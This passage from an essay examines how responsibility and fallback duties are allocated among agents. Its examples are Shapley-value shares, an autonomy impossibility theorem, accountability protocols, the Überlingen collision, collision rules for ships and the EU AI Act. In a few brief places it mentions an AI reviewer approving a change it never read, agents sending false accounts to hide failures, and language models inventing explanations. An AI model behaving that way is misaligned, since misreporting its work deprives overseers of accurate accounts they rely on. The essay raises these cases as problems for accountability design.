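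Jiang and Naumov object that this brings back the circle of blame, whereas second-order responsibility picks out B alone. Picking out one agent is useful if somebody has to be questioned first, but B is picked out only because it acted before C. If C had gone first and both had dumped, C would have been responsible instead, though both had acted the same way. Relying on the order is reasonable when it gives the earlier agent a real chance to make the other answerable, and arbitrary when it merely reflects which message arrived first.

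A third approach gives each agent a share of the responsibility. Mu and Najib (2026) developed it in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* for systems in which actions may fail by chance. In their example, two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow. Each car may fail to stop even if it brakes, with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. They crash unless at least one stops, and neither brakes.

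The shares come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The method adds the agents one at a time and measures how much each one's actual conduct raises the probability of the crash. It assumes that agents not yet added do whatever makes a crash least likely.

| Whose actual conduct counts | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both would brake) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
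| Only the first car's | 0.6 |
| Only the second car's | 0.2 |
| Both cars' | 1 |

Counting the first car first raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. Counting it second raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. Its share of the responsibility is the average of the two increases, 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 if counted first and 0.4 if counted second, so its share is 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work, which gave it a better chance of preventing the crash.

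The shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both cars had performed as well as they could. Mu and Najib assign it to nobody, which seems a sensible way to treat bad luck.

The same formula gives more intuitive answers than the counterfactual test for factories that decide at the same time.

| Stocks | Who dumps? | Counterfactually responsible | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
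| A 20 kg, B 10 kg | Both | A | A 1, B 0 |
| 10 kg each | Both | A and B | ½ each |
| 20 kg each | Both | Nobody | ½ each |
| 20 kg each | Only A | Nobody | A 1, B 0 |

In the last row, A's dumping kills the fish even if B does its best, so A is fully responsible. The gap disappears because the formula compares what A did with what a well-behaved group would have achieved, and doesn't require A to guarantee anything if B behaves badly.

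Shares have drawbacks too. Somebody has to estimate the probabilities they depend on, such as how often a reviewer misses a fault it has looked for. The calculation also goes through every subset of the agents. Mu and Najib show that it needs only a moderate amount of memory (the problem is in PSPACE), but it may still take a very long time.

Assigning two agents half the responsibility each doesn't settle which of them has to explain its actions. The division of tasks in the team's shared plan is a better way to decide that.

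### A theorem about unanswerable failures

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that sufficiently autonomous AI agents make it impossible to allocate responsibility properly. They require any legitimate allocation among individual people and AI agents to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only agents whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
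- Foreseeability: an agent's share is no larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given its own action.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share exceeds some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The paper measures an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence one another, for example when a doctor corrects a diagnostic system that then adapts to the corrections.

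The proof starts with an outcome that depends only on the members of the loop, so only they can bear responsibility for it. If the least autonomous AI agent in the loop has autonomy Λ, no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n members, their shares of responsibility add up to at most n(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, which contradicts completeness. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is unassigned.

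In the invented examples, a hospital system reaches 0.175, well below the threshold for its loop of three, and a group of trading agents comes close with 0.621. A system that drafts policy for officials is exempt because it gets no feedback from them while they decide.

The final arithmetic is correct, but the conditions conflict even without any AI. Suppose a man, acting alone, sets off fireworks on a dry hillside, knowing that there is a one in ten chance of starting a fire, and he starts one. Foreseeability limits his share of the responsibility to 0.1, but completeness requires it to be 1. They conflict because foreseeability treats the probability of an outcome as a limit on responsibility for it, yet a person who takes a small risk of a disaster can be fully responsible if it happens.

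This example has no loop, so it also contradicts the claim that responsibility can always be allocated in systems without loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that legitimate allocations exist below the threshold assumes that the agents' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but for the fireworks they add up to 0.1.

The step from autonomy to foresight has another problem: an agent can foresee a likely outcome even though highly autonomous partners may leave it with little information about what they will do. If nine in ten releases of a certain kind cause an outage, a reviewer who knows nothing about the deployer's plans can still predict with probability 0.9 that the next one will. In their appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive a limit on foresight that includes the outcome's prior probability, but their theorem leaves that probability out. The omission matters less for rare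 outcomes, but then the shares fall short of 1 mainly because the outcome is rare, as with the fireworks, and not because the partners are autonomous.

The completeness requirement, that the shares of responsibility add up to 1, is also doubtful. Mu and Najib's car example leaves 0.12 unallocated, with no apparent error in the accounting. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance, and show that a weaker requirement, that the shares add up to at least γ, only raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n. They also mention that courts can hold several defendants jointly liable for harm that nobody can divide. Each defendant may then have to pay for all of the harm, so courts don't need shares that add up to 1.

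They conclude that audits and transparency cannot solve the problem "at a fixed autonomy level". But they also say that transparency lowers an agent's measured autonomy by making its beliefs less independent of its supervisor's, so even on their own account transparency could help in practice. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems all agree with the theorem, but they say this confirms only that the model is internally consistent.

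Tibebu and Shemtaga also concede that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and that assigning shares of blame to coalitions might restore a full allocation. An owner can accept liability in advance for whatever its agents do. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, responsibility for artificial agents' actions should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers anyway. The theorem is a good reason not to limit blame by foresight while insisting on allocating all of it, but it does not prove a limit on how autonomous accountable agents can be.

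### Reporting to someone who can treat the problem

Deciding who is responsible for a failure doesn't repair it. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, point out that punishing an agent that has done its best also does little good. If a fallen tree blocks the only road to a customer, fining the courier doesn't get the parcel delivered. Whoever knows about the tree has to tell someone who can deal with it.

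They therefore treat accountability as a way to get information. An accountability agreement, written AA(x, y, r, u), means that once condition r holds, agent y may ask agent x for an account of task u, and x must give one. The agreement doesn't oblige x to carry out the task, but x must be able to find out what happened, either because it is responsible for the task or because it has its own accountability agreements with the agents that are responsible.

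Baldoni and colleagues use the example of a yoghurt production line. A robotic arm takes a cup from storage while a sensor has the filler moved into place. The filler fills the cup, and a packager puts on the lid. A supervisor does none of this work but is accountable to a user for the whole line, because it is allowed to ask each of the other agents about its own step. If the user wants to know why a cup is empty, the supervisor asks the filler and passes the answer back. Baldoni and colleagues prove that such a chain exists for every step if the agreements follow the division of tasks.

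Now the stock runs out when the lids should go on. The designers have foreseen this and given the supervisor the additional task of ordering more. The repair then takes four steps:

1. The supervisor asks what happened.
2. The request creates a duty for the agent on the line to give an account.
3. The agent reports that the stock has run out.
4. The report creates a duty for the supervisor to order more.

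Baldoni and colleagues have the filler send this report. But they make the packager responsible for the lids, so having the packager send it would fit their own rules better.

Steps 2 and 4 are the kind of norms missing from the software company's list. An agent that can't finish its task gets a new duty that it can still fulfil, and the duty to repair falls on an agent that can carry it out. Reporting is needed because the agent that notices a problem often can't fix it, and often no agent that could fix it knows about it. The account also includes what happened, so the supervisor can choose a suitable remedy. In the software team, a reviewer whose file never loads could report this to whichever agent assigns reviews, and that agent would then have to find another reviewer. Law can also impose duties to report and correct, as the EU AI Act does.

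The recovery can itself fail, for example because the supplier has no stock. Designers can add another recovery for that case, and another after it, as in the chains of repair for the cottage fence, but Baldoni and colleagues accept that designers have to stop somewhere.

A less obvious weakness is that the norms, as written, require an agent to give an account only when the other agent asks. A supervisor with no reason to suspect anything will not ask, so the agents should have to report by a set time, like the swimmers in the rescue. Even then, an agent trying to hide its failure may send a false account. The method also covers only problems the designers foresaw. If a different problem arises, the supervisor may receive an accurate report and have no duty to act on it.

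Programmers can try the approach in JaCaMo, a platform for building organisations of agents. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues added one extension for handling exceptions and another for these chains of feedback (*Robust JaCaMo Applications via Exceptions and Accountability*, 2023).

### Information, debate and judgment

An agent can account for a foreseen problem with a short list of events, but agents have to discuss a problem nobody foresaw. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how other fields understand accountability and adopts three phases from public administration research. In the information phase, an agent reports its conduct to the agent it is accountable to. In the debating phase, the second agent asks further questions, and the first explains or defends what it did. In the judgment phase, the second agent reaches a verdict and decides what should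 follow.

The remedy may be a punishment, but it may also be correcting the error, compensating those harmed, or changing the rules or procedures so that the failure doesn't happen again. Cranefield and Oren regard Baldoni and colleagues' method as a sound way to implement the first phase when agents share a view of the task and can put everything in one report. Agents from different organisations may not share such a view, in which case the debate is necessary.

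They illustrate the process with an invented earthquake. A robot bringing supplies to injured people gives way to another that is rescuing casualties on the same narrow route. The first robot takes a detour, encounters a hazard that isn't on its map, and delivers the supplies hours late. The condition of the injured gets much worse.

The human operator asks the delivery robot which route it took and why it didn't take the direct one, and then asks the rescue robot why it was in the way. Both answers are satisfactory. The operator then asks why the delivery robot didn't request a new aerial map. It replies that its norms allow such a request only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

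No robot has broken a rule, so a search for violations would find nothing. The fault is in the norm, so the operator lowers the limit from a day to an hour. A drone is sent to deliver the supplies to the people still waiting. The operator also has the mapping drones fly more often and postpones their maintenance to make time for the extra flights.

A few days later, several mapping drones stop working because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a technician about the likely effects. From then on, anyone who wants to reduce maintenance has to consult one. The remedy for one failure causes the next, and the supervisor discovers this only because the operator, who judged the robots, is accountable too.

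The scenario is fictional, and Cranefield and Oren offer it as a goal for research. They list problems that designers would have to solve first. One is deciding what an agent should record. It needs to keep what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and what happened, but nobody can be certain beforehand which details will matter, and records may expose other people's private information. Another is deciding when to ask for an account. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and the trip takes 31, an inquiry would normally take more effort than it is worth, unless the passenger has missed an expensive flight.

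It is also unclear what counts as an account. A complete record of a task may be accurate but useless to someone without time to read it. A summary is easier to use, but the agent under examination decides what to leave out. Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models could help with the debate and the choice of remedy, but warn that the models may make things up. A language model may also make things up when it gives the account, so the deployer should check a reviewer's explanation against the log.

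Agents must not be able to blame every failure on chance, but they must not be held to an impossible standard either. Cranefield and Oren suggest judging them by best practice, as people judge a city whose drains can cope with a storm that comes once every 20 years but not with one that comes once every 100. Somebody then has to define best practice for a reviewing agent and revise the definition as the agents improve.

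Remedies also tend to accumulate. Cranefield and Oren mention universities that respond to past mistakes by demanding more and more paperwork from all their staff. In the earthquake story, a drone falls because its battery check doesn't account for cold, and the operator changes the check for every drone, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. If the reviewer approved the change unread because the file hadn't loaded, the company could respond by requiring two reviews of every change. Making the deployment tool reject an approval when the file never opened would take less work and probably be more effective.

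## Aircraft and ships on collision course: rules for when the other does not comply

Most of the cases so far are puzzles, models or simulations. Aviation and shipping have working rules for the same problem, and accident investigators have studied what happens when those rules fail. Both fields give two parties on a collision course complementary duties, so each can predict what the other should do. The rules also have to cover what one party should do when the other does not comply.

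### One climbs, the other descends

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, works on board airliners, independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and altitude, and estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "Climb, climb". These instructions are always to go up or down, never to turn.

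When both aircraft carry the device, the two units coordinate over a radio link. According to a guide by the FAA, the US aviation authority, the first unit to identify the threat chooses a direction and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches, a tie-break that the two drivers on the one-lane road lacked.

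TCAS assumes that a pilot responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. It also assumes that the other aircraft will not make a manoeuvre that defeats the advisory. According to the FAA, safety studies found that the system would cause a few near-collisions but would reduce the total number by more than 90 percent.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying north and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet flying west were both at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both carried TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives the following sequence, with times in UTC.

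| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Level flight | The controller in Zurich orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the crew obeys | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the crew has just begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | The controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it |
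| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "Increase descent"; the crew obeys | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS: "Increase climb"; the crew keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either set of instructions alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

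The Boeing's crew did what TCAS required, but descending was safe only if they could count on the Tupolev not to descend too. When they obeyed the instruction to descend faster, the difference in altitude between the aircraft shrank. Neither crew could judge the other's flight path by eye until it was too late to avoid a collision, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots.

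In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on that flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS took priority, and the BFU notes that the decision to keep descending did not take into account the likelihood that the other aircraft had received the opposite instruction.

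The controller didn't know about that instruction either. He was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich eleven times, but couldn't get through. After seeing the Tupolev begin its descent, the controller considered the problem solved and turned to a delayed Airbus. The Airbus crew's radio call drowned out part of the Boeing's report. The controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

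### Which instruction comes first

The Tupolev's crew could not obey both air traffic control and TCAS, and the rules did not make clear which took priority. The international standards prohibited pilots from manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but this provision was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. Another document stated that nothing in the procedures should prevent pilots from using their best judgement. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The BFU counted these unclear and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

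An October 2002 recommendation would require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This makes the advisory an exception to the duty to obey the controller, so a pilot who leaves the assigned altitude to follow one breaks no rule.

Germany's aeronautical handbook already contained a contrary-to-duty obligation for pilots who did not follow an advisory. Pilots should follow an advisory unless they can see the other aircraft and judge that they needn't change course. Those who decide not to follow it should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because the system may be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge. If the Tupolev had ignored "Climb" but stayed level, the Boeing's descent would probably have put several hundred feet between them, which could have saved both aircraft.

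Once a pilot reported following an advisory, the controller also had a duty not to change that aircraft's path, and was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. This depended on the controller hearing the report, so the BFU also recommended developing a way for TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically. The BFU could be frank in its report about everyone's part in the accident because German law limits such investigations to preventing future accidents and excludes assigning blame.

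### Reversing the instructions

The TCAS units on both aircraft, which ran version 7.0, were able to reverse their advisories during an encounter. The BFU lists four conditions for this:

- The new direction had to promise more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude, in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
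- At least four seconds had to remain before the calculated moment of collision.

These conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust in the system, but at Überlingen they prevented a needed reversal. In what the FAA calls a "vertical chase", two aircraft descend together at similar speeds and may never be 100 feet apart, which makes them likely to collide and also blocks the reversal.

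Analysts had predicted this weakness from simulations in 2000, before the accident, according to *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. It contributed to a serious incident over Japan in 2001, and in five years analysts found eight other cases in Europe in which only chance had prevented a collision. A correction had already been proposed when the two aircraft collided over Überlingen. In a later simulation of that accident, the correction reversed the advisories, which would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new advisory too.

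That first proposal was too limited. Among other criticisms, EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) says that it could improve the reversals in only half of the encounters of one type. The report also sets out a rule to prevent reversals that are likely to make the aircraft cross each other's altitude twice. An improved proposal became part of version 7.1, which the standards bodies approved in 2008.

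SKYbrary, an aviation safety encyclopedia, describes the new logic in *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022). When both aircraft carry TCAS, the system monitors whether each is moving as its advisory requires. If one is not responding correctly, the system can reverse its instruction to the aircraft that is complying. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) explains that it can do so even when the two are within 100 feet of each other in altitude. The coordination link then gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

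With a reversal, the Boeing at Überlingen would have received "Climb, climb now" and the Tupolev an instruction to descend, which it was already doing. Reversing works because it fits the instructions to the behaviour of the crew that isn't following them. If the other aircraft has no TCAS, version 7.1 can still reverse its own aircraft's instruction when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

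The duties can be written as follows, where A is the aircraft first told to climb and B the one first told to descend. As before, O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case, given p.

| Duty | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A follows its advisory | O(A climbs / first advisory) | Primary |
| B follows its advisory | O(B descends / first advisory) | Primary |
| If A does not climb, it at least does not descend | O(A does not descend / A does not climb) | Contrary-to-duty, same crew |
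| If A descends after B and TCAS reverses, B climbs | O(B climbs / A descends and TCAS reverses) | Contrary-to-duty, other crew |
| After the reversal, A descends | O(A descends / A descends and TCAS reverses) | New duty for the crew that failed |

The last line makes sense because A could still climb, and after the reversal it must not. It therefore differs from the account on which not buying a ticket becomes obligatory once it is too late to buy one, though the two may look alike. But the last line also means that the crew that caused the problem ends up complying fully with its current instruction. Investigators can still establish what happened only because the aircraft's recorders keep the original advisory.

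The reversal is dangerous if A's crew finally obeys "Climb" just as B's crew obeys "Climb now", because the two aircraft will again move in the same direction. Both crews have to respond quickly to the latest instruction. The FAA guide adds that TCAS can make only one such reversal in a coordinated encounter, so if a crew changes its mind afterwards, the system may be unable to switch the roles back.

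### How much risk the change removed

An earlier study for EUROCONTROL estimated that aircraft with version 7.0 in European airspace faced a risk equivalent to one collision every three years, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. That was more than 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment faults. If every aircraft had version 7.1, the interval would rise to 12 years, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. That would cut the estimated risk by about three quarters.

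That estimate covers two faults, one in the reversal logic and one in the wording of an instruction. Version 7.0 told pilots "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to slow a climb or descent, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off", which took the designers little work and removed the misunderstanding more easily than any fallback duty could have.

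EUROCONTROL recalculated the risk in 2010 using newer British and French data. In 3.4 million flight hours, analysts found two reversal failures and two cases of pilots misreading the other instruction. Adding these to the older data changed the estimate for version 7.0 from one collision every three years to one every 7.5 years. Four events are not much to base a rate on. The improvement to 12 years would look much smaller if measured from the newer figure, but the revised risk was still about ten times the tolerable rate. The European Union (2025) now requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry version 7.1 or a newer system called ACAS Xa.

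### Keep your course, then may act, then must act

Ships have no device that assigns them opposite manoeuvres. They follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs). When two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. Lords Briggs and Hamblen, in a UK Supreme Court judgment, call this vessel the "give-way vessel" and the other the "stand-on vessel".

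Rule 17 first requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed, which makes it easier for the other vessel to avoid it. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* points out that the vessels might still collide if both change course. The same article stresses that the regulations give no vessel a right of way, and the stand-on vessel's priority is mostly a duty to be predictable.

An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1965) criticised the older rules for making the stand-on vessel, then called "privileged", keep its course and speed until a collision was imminent, and only then letting it manoeuvre. The 1972 rules have an intermediate stage. According to North of England P&I Association's *Rule 17* (2016), the stand-on vessel may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action. When the vessels are so close that the give-way vessel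 can no longer prevent a collision by itself, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help to avoid one.

The rule consists of the following norms, where G is the give-way vessel, S is the stand-on vessel, and P(q/p) means that q is permitted given p.

| Stage | What the rule requires or allows | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | G keeps out of the way | O(G keeps clear / risk of collision) |
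| 1 | S keeps its course and speed | O(S holds / no apparent failure by G) |
| 2 | S may act to avoid the collision | P(S manoeuvres / G is apparently failing) |
| 3 | S must act | O(S takes the best action / G alone cannot prevent a collision) |

In the second stage, the stand-on vessel may turn but does not have to. This freedom is sensible for a captain who has to judge another captain's intentions, but it makes the stand-on vessel harder to predict just when the give-way vessel may be about to notice the danger and turn.

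The third stage starts when the vessels reach that position "from any cause", so the stand-on vessel doesn't have to establish whether the other vessel's crew was careless or its steering had failed. The duty to act at this stage could also apply when nobody had violated a duty, for example if two ships discovered each other only at close range, so it isn't purely a contrary-to-duty obligation. Tying this last duty to the danger instead of the violation is a good choice, since nobody in that situation has time to work out who is at fault.

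Rule 17 ends by confirming that none of this releases the give-way vessel from its obligation to keep out of the way. FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel* reproduces the wording from the US inland version. The clause also matters in practice, because by the third stage the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone, and the stand-on vessel may not be able to either, so it may take both of them. If the give-way vessel's duty expired when the stand-on vessel's duty to act began, the give-way vessel could stop trying just when the other needed its help.

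### Both parties changing course at once

The two systems solve the same problem in almost opposite ways.

| | TCAS version 7.1 | Rule 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the new duty | One aircraft moves against its advisory, and the two stay close in altitude | The give-way vessel is apparently failing (S may act) or can't prevent the collision alone (S must act) |
| Who applies the trigger | The device | The stand-on vessel's crew |
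| Non-complying party's duty afterwards | The opposite of its first instruction | The same as before |
| Protection against a double change | Opposite instructions over a radio link | A period in which only one vessel moves, then a limit on turning to port |
| Evidence about the other | Transponder replies | Watching the other vessel |

In the second stage, the stand-on vessel should, if it can, avoid turning to port (left) when the give-way vessel is on its port side. The give-way vessel would normally turn to starboard (right) to pass behind it, and a turn to port would put the stand-on vessel in that path. The rule lets the crews exclude one of the worst combinations of manoeuvres without exchanging a message. It reduces the risk of collision but doesn't remove it, because slowing down or turning to starboard could still go wrong if the other vessel reacts late.

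On paper, TCAS offers a much stronger guarantee than Rule 17, because its instructions to the two aircraft are always complementary. But the guarantee does not cover what the pilots do, and at Überlingen both aircraft descended. Rule 17 relies on the ships moving slowly enough for each crew to see what the other ship is doing, and does not coordinate a second manoeuvre. Agreeing on who moves first can also help settle who is responsible, as it did with the factories, although a late change of course makes the order harder to establish.

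Each system also lacks some information about the other craft. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and its advisories depend on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately. A ship's crew can see the other vessel's course but can't be sure what its captain plans to do. A vessel that hasn't turned yet might be ignoring the rules or about to turn, and waiting to find out leaves less time to avoid a collision.

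### Rule 17 in autonomous ships

A ship's officer can decide from experience when a failure has "become apparent", but a program needs a test for it. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) observes that the COLREGs give no standard numerical definition of terms such as "safe distance", and that checking whether algorithms apply the rules reliably is still a major challenge. One approach it describes uses fuzzy logic, which grades how well a situation fits a term on a scale from 0 to 1. That may describe an officer's judgement well, but the program still needs a threshold on the scale at which it turns the ship.

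A simpler option is to set deadlines. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the give-way duty as a formula in temporal logic, which can express when things must happen. If an encounter persists, the give-way vessel must make the required manoeuvre within a fixed time, and the collision risk must be resolved within twice that time. The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed until then.

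The formula is meant for training and testing the give-way vessel, but a designer could also use it as the stand-on vessel's trigger. If the first deadline passes without a visible turn, the failure has become apparent and the second stage begins. The difficulty is choosing the deadline, and a simulation published the same year shows how much the outcome depends on it.

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) presents a model that steers simulated ships by the rules. A give-way vessel slows down and turns, while a stand-on vessel gets no steering or speed commands because it has to keep its course and speed. In tests on 2,000 traffic scenarios, a container ship complied with the rules in 96% of cases and a tanker in 92%. About 3 to 4% of the scenarios ended in a collision.

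With a shorter time limit for the manoeuvre, the tanker had complied in only 85% of cases, mainly because it performed poorly when giving way in crossings. Allowing 15 more seconds raised the figure to 92%, so some of the tankers counted as violators under the shorter limit were just slow to turn. A stand-on vessel using that limit as its trigger could have started its own manoeuvre while the tanker was already turning, and Rule 17 is meant to avoid both ships manoeuvring at once. A longer limit would cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to respond to a tanker that was actually ignoring the rules. Heavy ships probably need a different limit from small ones.

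The sailing model gives the stand-on vessel only the duties in the first stage of Rule 17, which are enough as long as the other vessel gives way. A ship at sea also needs the other two stages, and to apply them it has to know what the other vessel is doing. *Staying on Spec* (2026) examines how to check traffic rules in real time when this is uncertain. Instead of predicting a single path, it uses recorded data to calculate a "reachable set", the range of states the other vessel could be in after a given time. This could help a stand-on vessel distinguish a ship that has not turned yet from one that can no longer turn in time. The third stage depends on this distinction because it begins when no action by the give-way vessel alone would be enough to avoid a collision.

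A planner can also represent the last stage as an order of priority. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) ranks avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the encounter rules, citing Rule 17's final stage and a general provision in Rule 2. This resembles the severity order for the sea guard, in which the agents accepted a lesser violation to prevent a worse one. The ranking works well in an emergency, because the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course can never require it to hit another ship. But the middle stage still needs its own condition, because a planner that predicts danger too readily might use the same ranking to turn in the first stage, before the other vessel has had a fair chance to give way.

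The same work also addresses a larger gap in the COLREGs, which assign duties only to pairs of vessels. Suppose ship A has ship B on its left and ship C on its right, and both are crossing its path. A should keep its course for B and change it for C. A cannot meet both duties, even though no ship has broken a rule, and B cannot tell whether A is turning because it has seen C or is breaking the rules. The planner extends the pairwise rules to any number of ships by treating their movements as a game in which each ship ranks its objectives. A similar problem arises with TCAS when several aircraft converge. TCAS can combine instructions, such as "Do not climb" and "Do not descend", but the FAA warns that the result may not provide the desired separation from every aircraft.

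## The EU AI Act: when one party's failure creates another's duty

Rule 17 and TCAS mostly concern two crews that can watch or signal each other. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, divides duties among many parties that may never deal with each other directly. Its most detailed rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include remote biometric identification and safety components of medical devices. The main parties are:

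- the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name
- the importer, which brings a foreign provider's system onto the EU market
- the deployer, which uses the system in its work
- the notified body, which checks whether systems meet the requirements and issues certificates
- the notifying authority, which approves notified bodies in its country and monitors them

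All of these are people or organisations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definitions: a provider is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", while an AI system is "machine-based". An AI agent that approves a change without reading it therefore cannot violate the Act, though the company that provides or uses the agent can. The law mentions AI agents only as something to inspect: the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that notified bodies can apply to assess. Although the Act places its duties on people and organisations, designers of agent teams can borrow its way of writing fallback duties.

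### A provider that doubts its own system

Article 16 gives providers the primary obligation to make sure that their high-risk systems meet the requirements. The next few articles set out the fallback duties. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has already put on the market or into service does not conform, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and to tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers.

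If the provider learns that the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem. It must also inform the market surveillance authorities, which supervise products already on sale, and any notified body that certified the system.

This fallback duty belongs to the party whose system is at fault, like the apology someone owes after breaking a promise. Unlike the fence rules, it doesn't rank its remedies. The provider chooses among the four "as appropriate". This makes sense because the provider usually knows the most about the fault, but it also has the most to lose from a recall.

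### When somebody else has failed

An importer must verify that a system conforms before placing it on the market. An importer with sufficient reason to consider that the system does not conform, or that somebody has falsified it or its documents, must keep it off the market until it does conform (quoted in Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025, *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*). The provider's failure therefore gives the importer a duty that it can easily meet, even if it cannot repair the system.

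Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend the use and inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor. As in the last stage of Rule 17, the duty arises from the danger, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

The clearest case of one party's failure creating another's duty concerns the inspectors. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* gives the procedure for a notified body that falls short:

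1. If the notifying authority has sufficient reason to consider that the body no longer meets the requirements, or is failing in its obligations, it must investigate without delay.
2. It must tell the body what the objections are and let it respond.
3. If it concludes that the body has failed, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is.
4. It must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states.

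The procedure has two thresholds. Suspicion is enough to start an investigation, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but the authority may remove the body only after hearing from it and reaching a conclusion. The software company could likewise have its deploying agent hold a change as soon as the log looks suspicious, but stop sending work to the reviewer only after checking whether, for example, the file failed to load.

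Removing a notified body also leaves no one to monitor the systems it certified. The body must inform the affected providers within 10 days, and the authority must make it suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. If the authority has withdrawn the designation entirely, the other certificates stay valid for nine months on two conditions. An authority in the provider's country must confirm that the systems present no risk. Another notified body must confirm in writing that it takes immediate responsibility for them, and must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

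Article 36 doesn't require any other body to take over. If none does, the certificates lapse. This is inconvenient for the provider but probably safe for everyone else, unlike in the swimmer example, where children drowned when nobody took over the absent swimmer's share.

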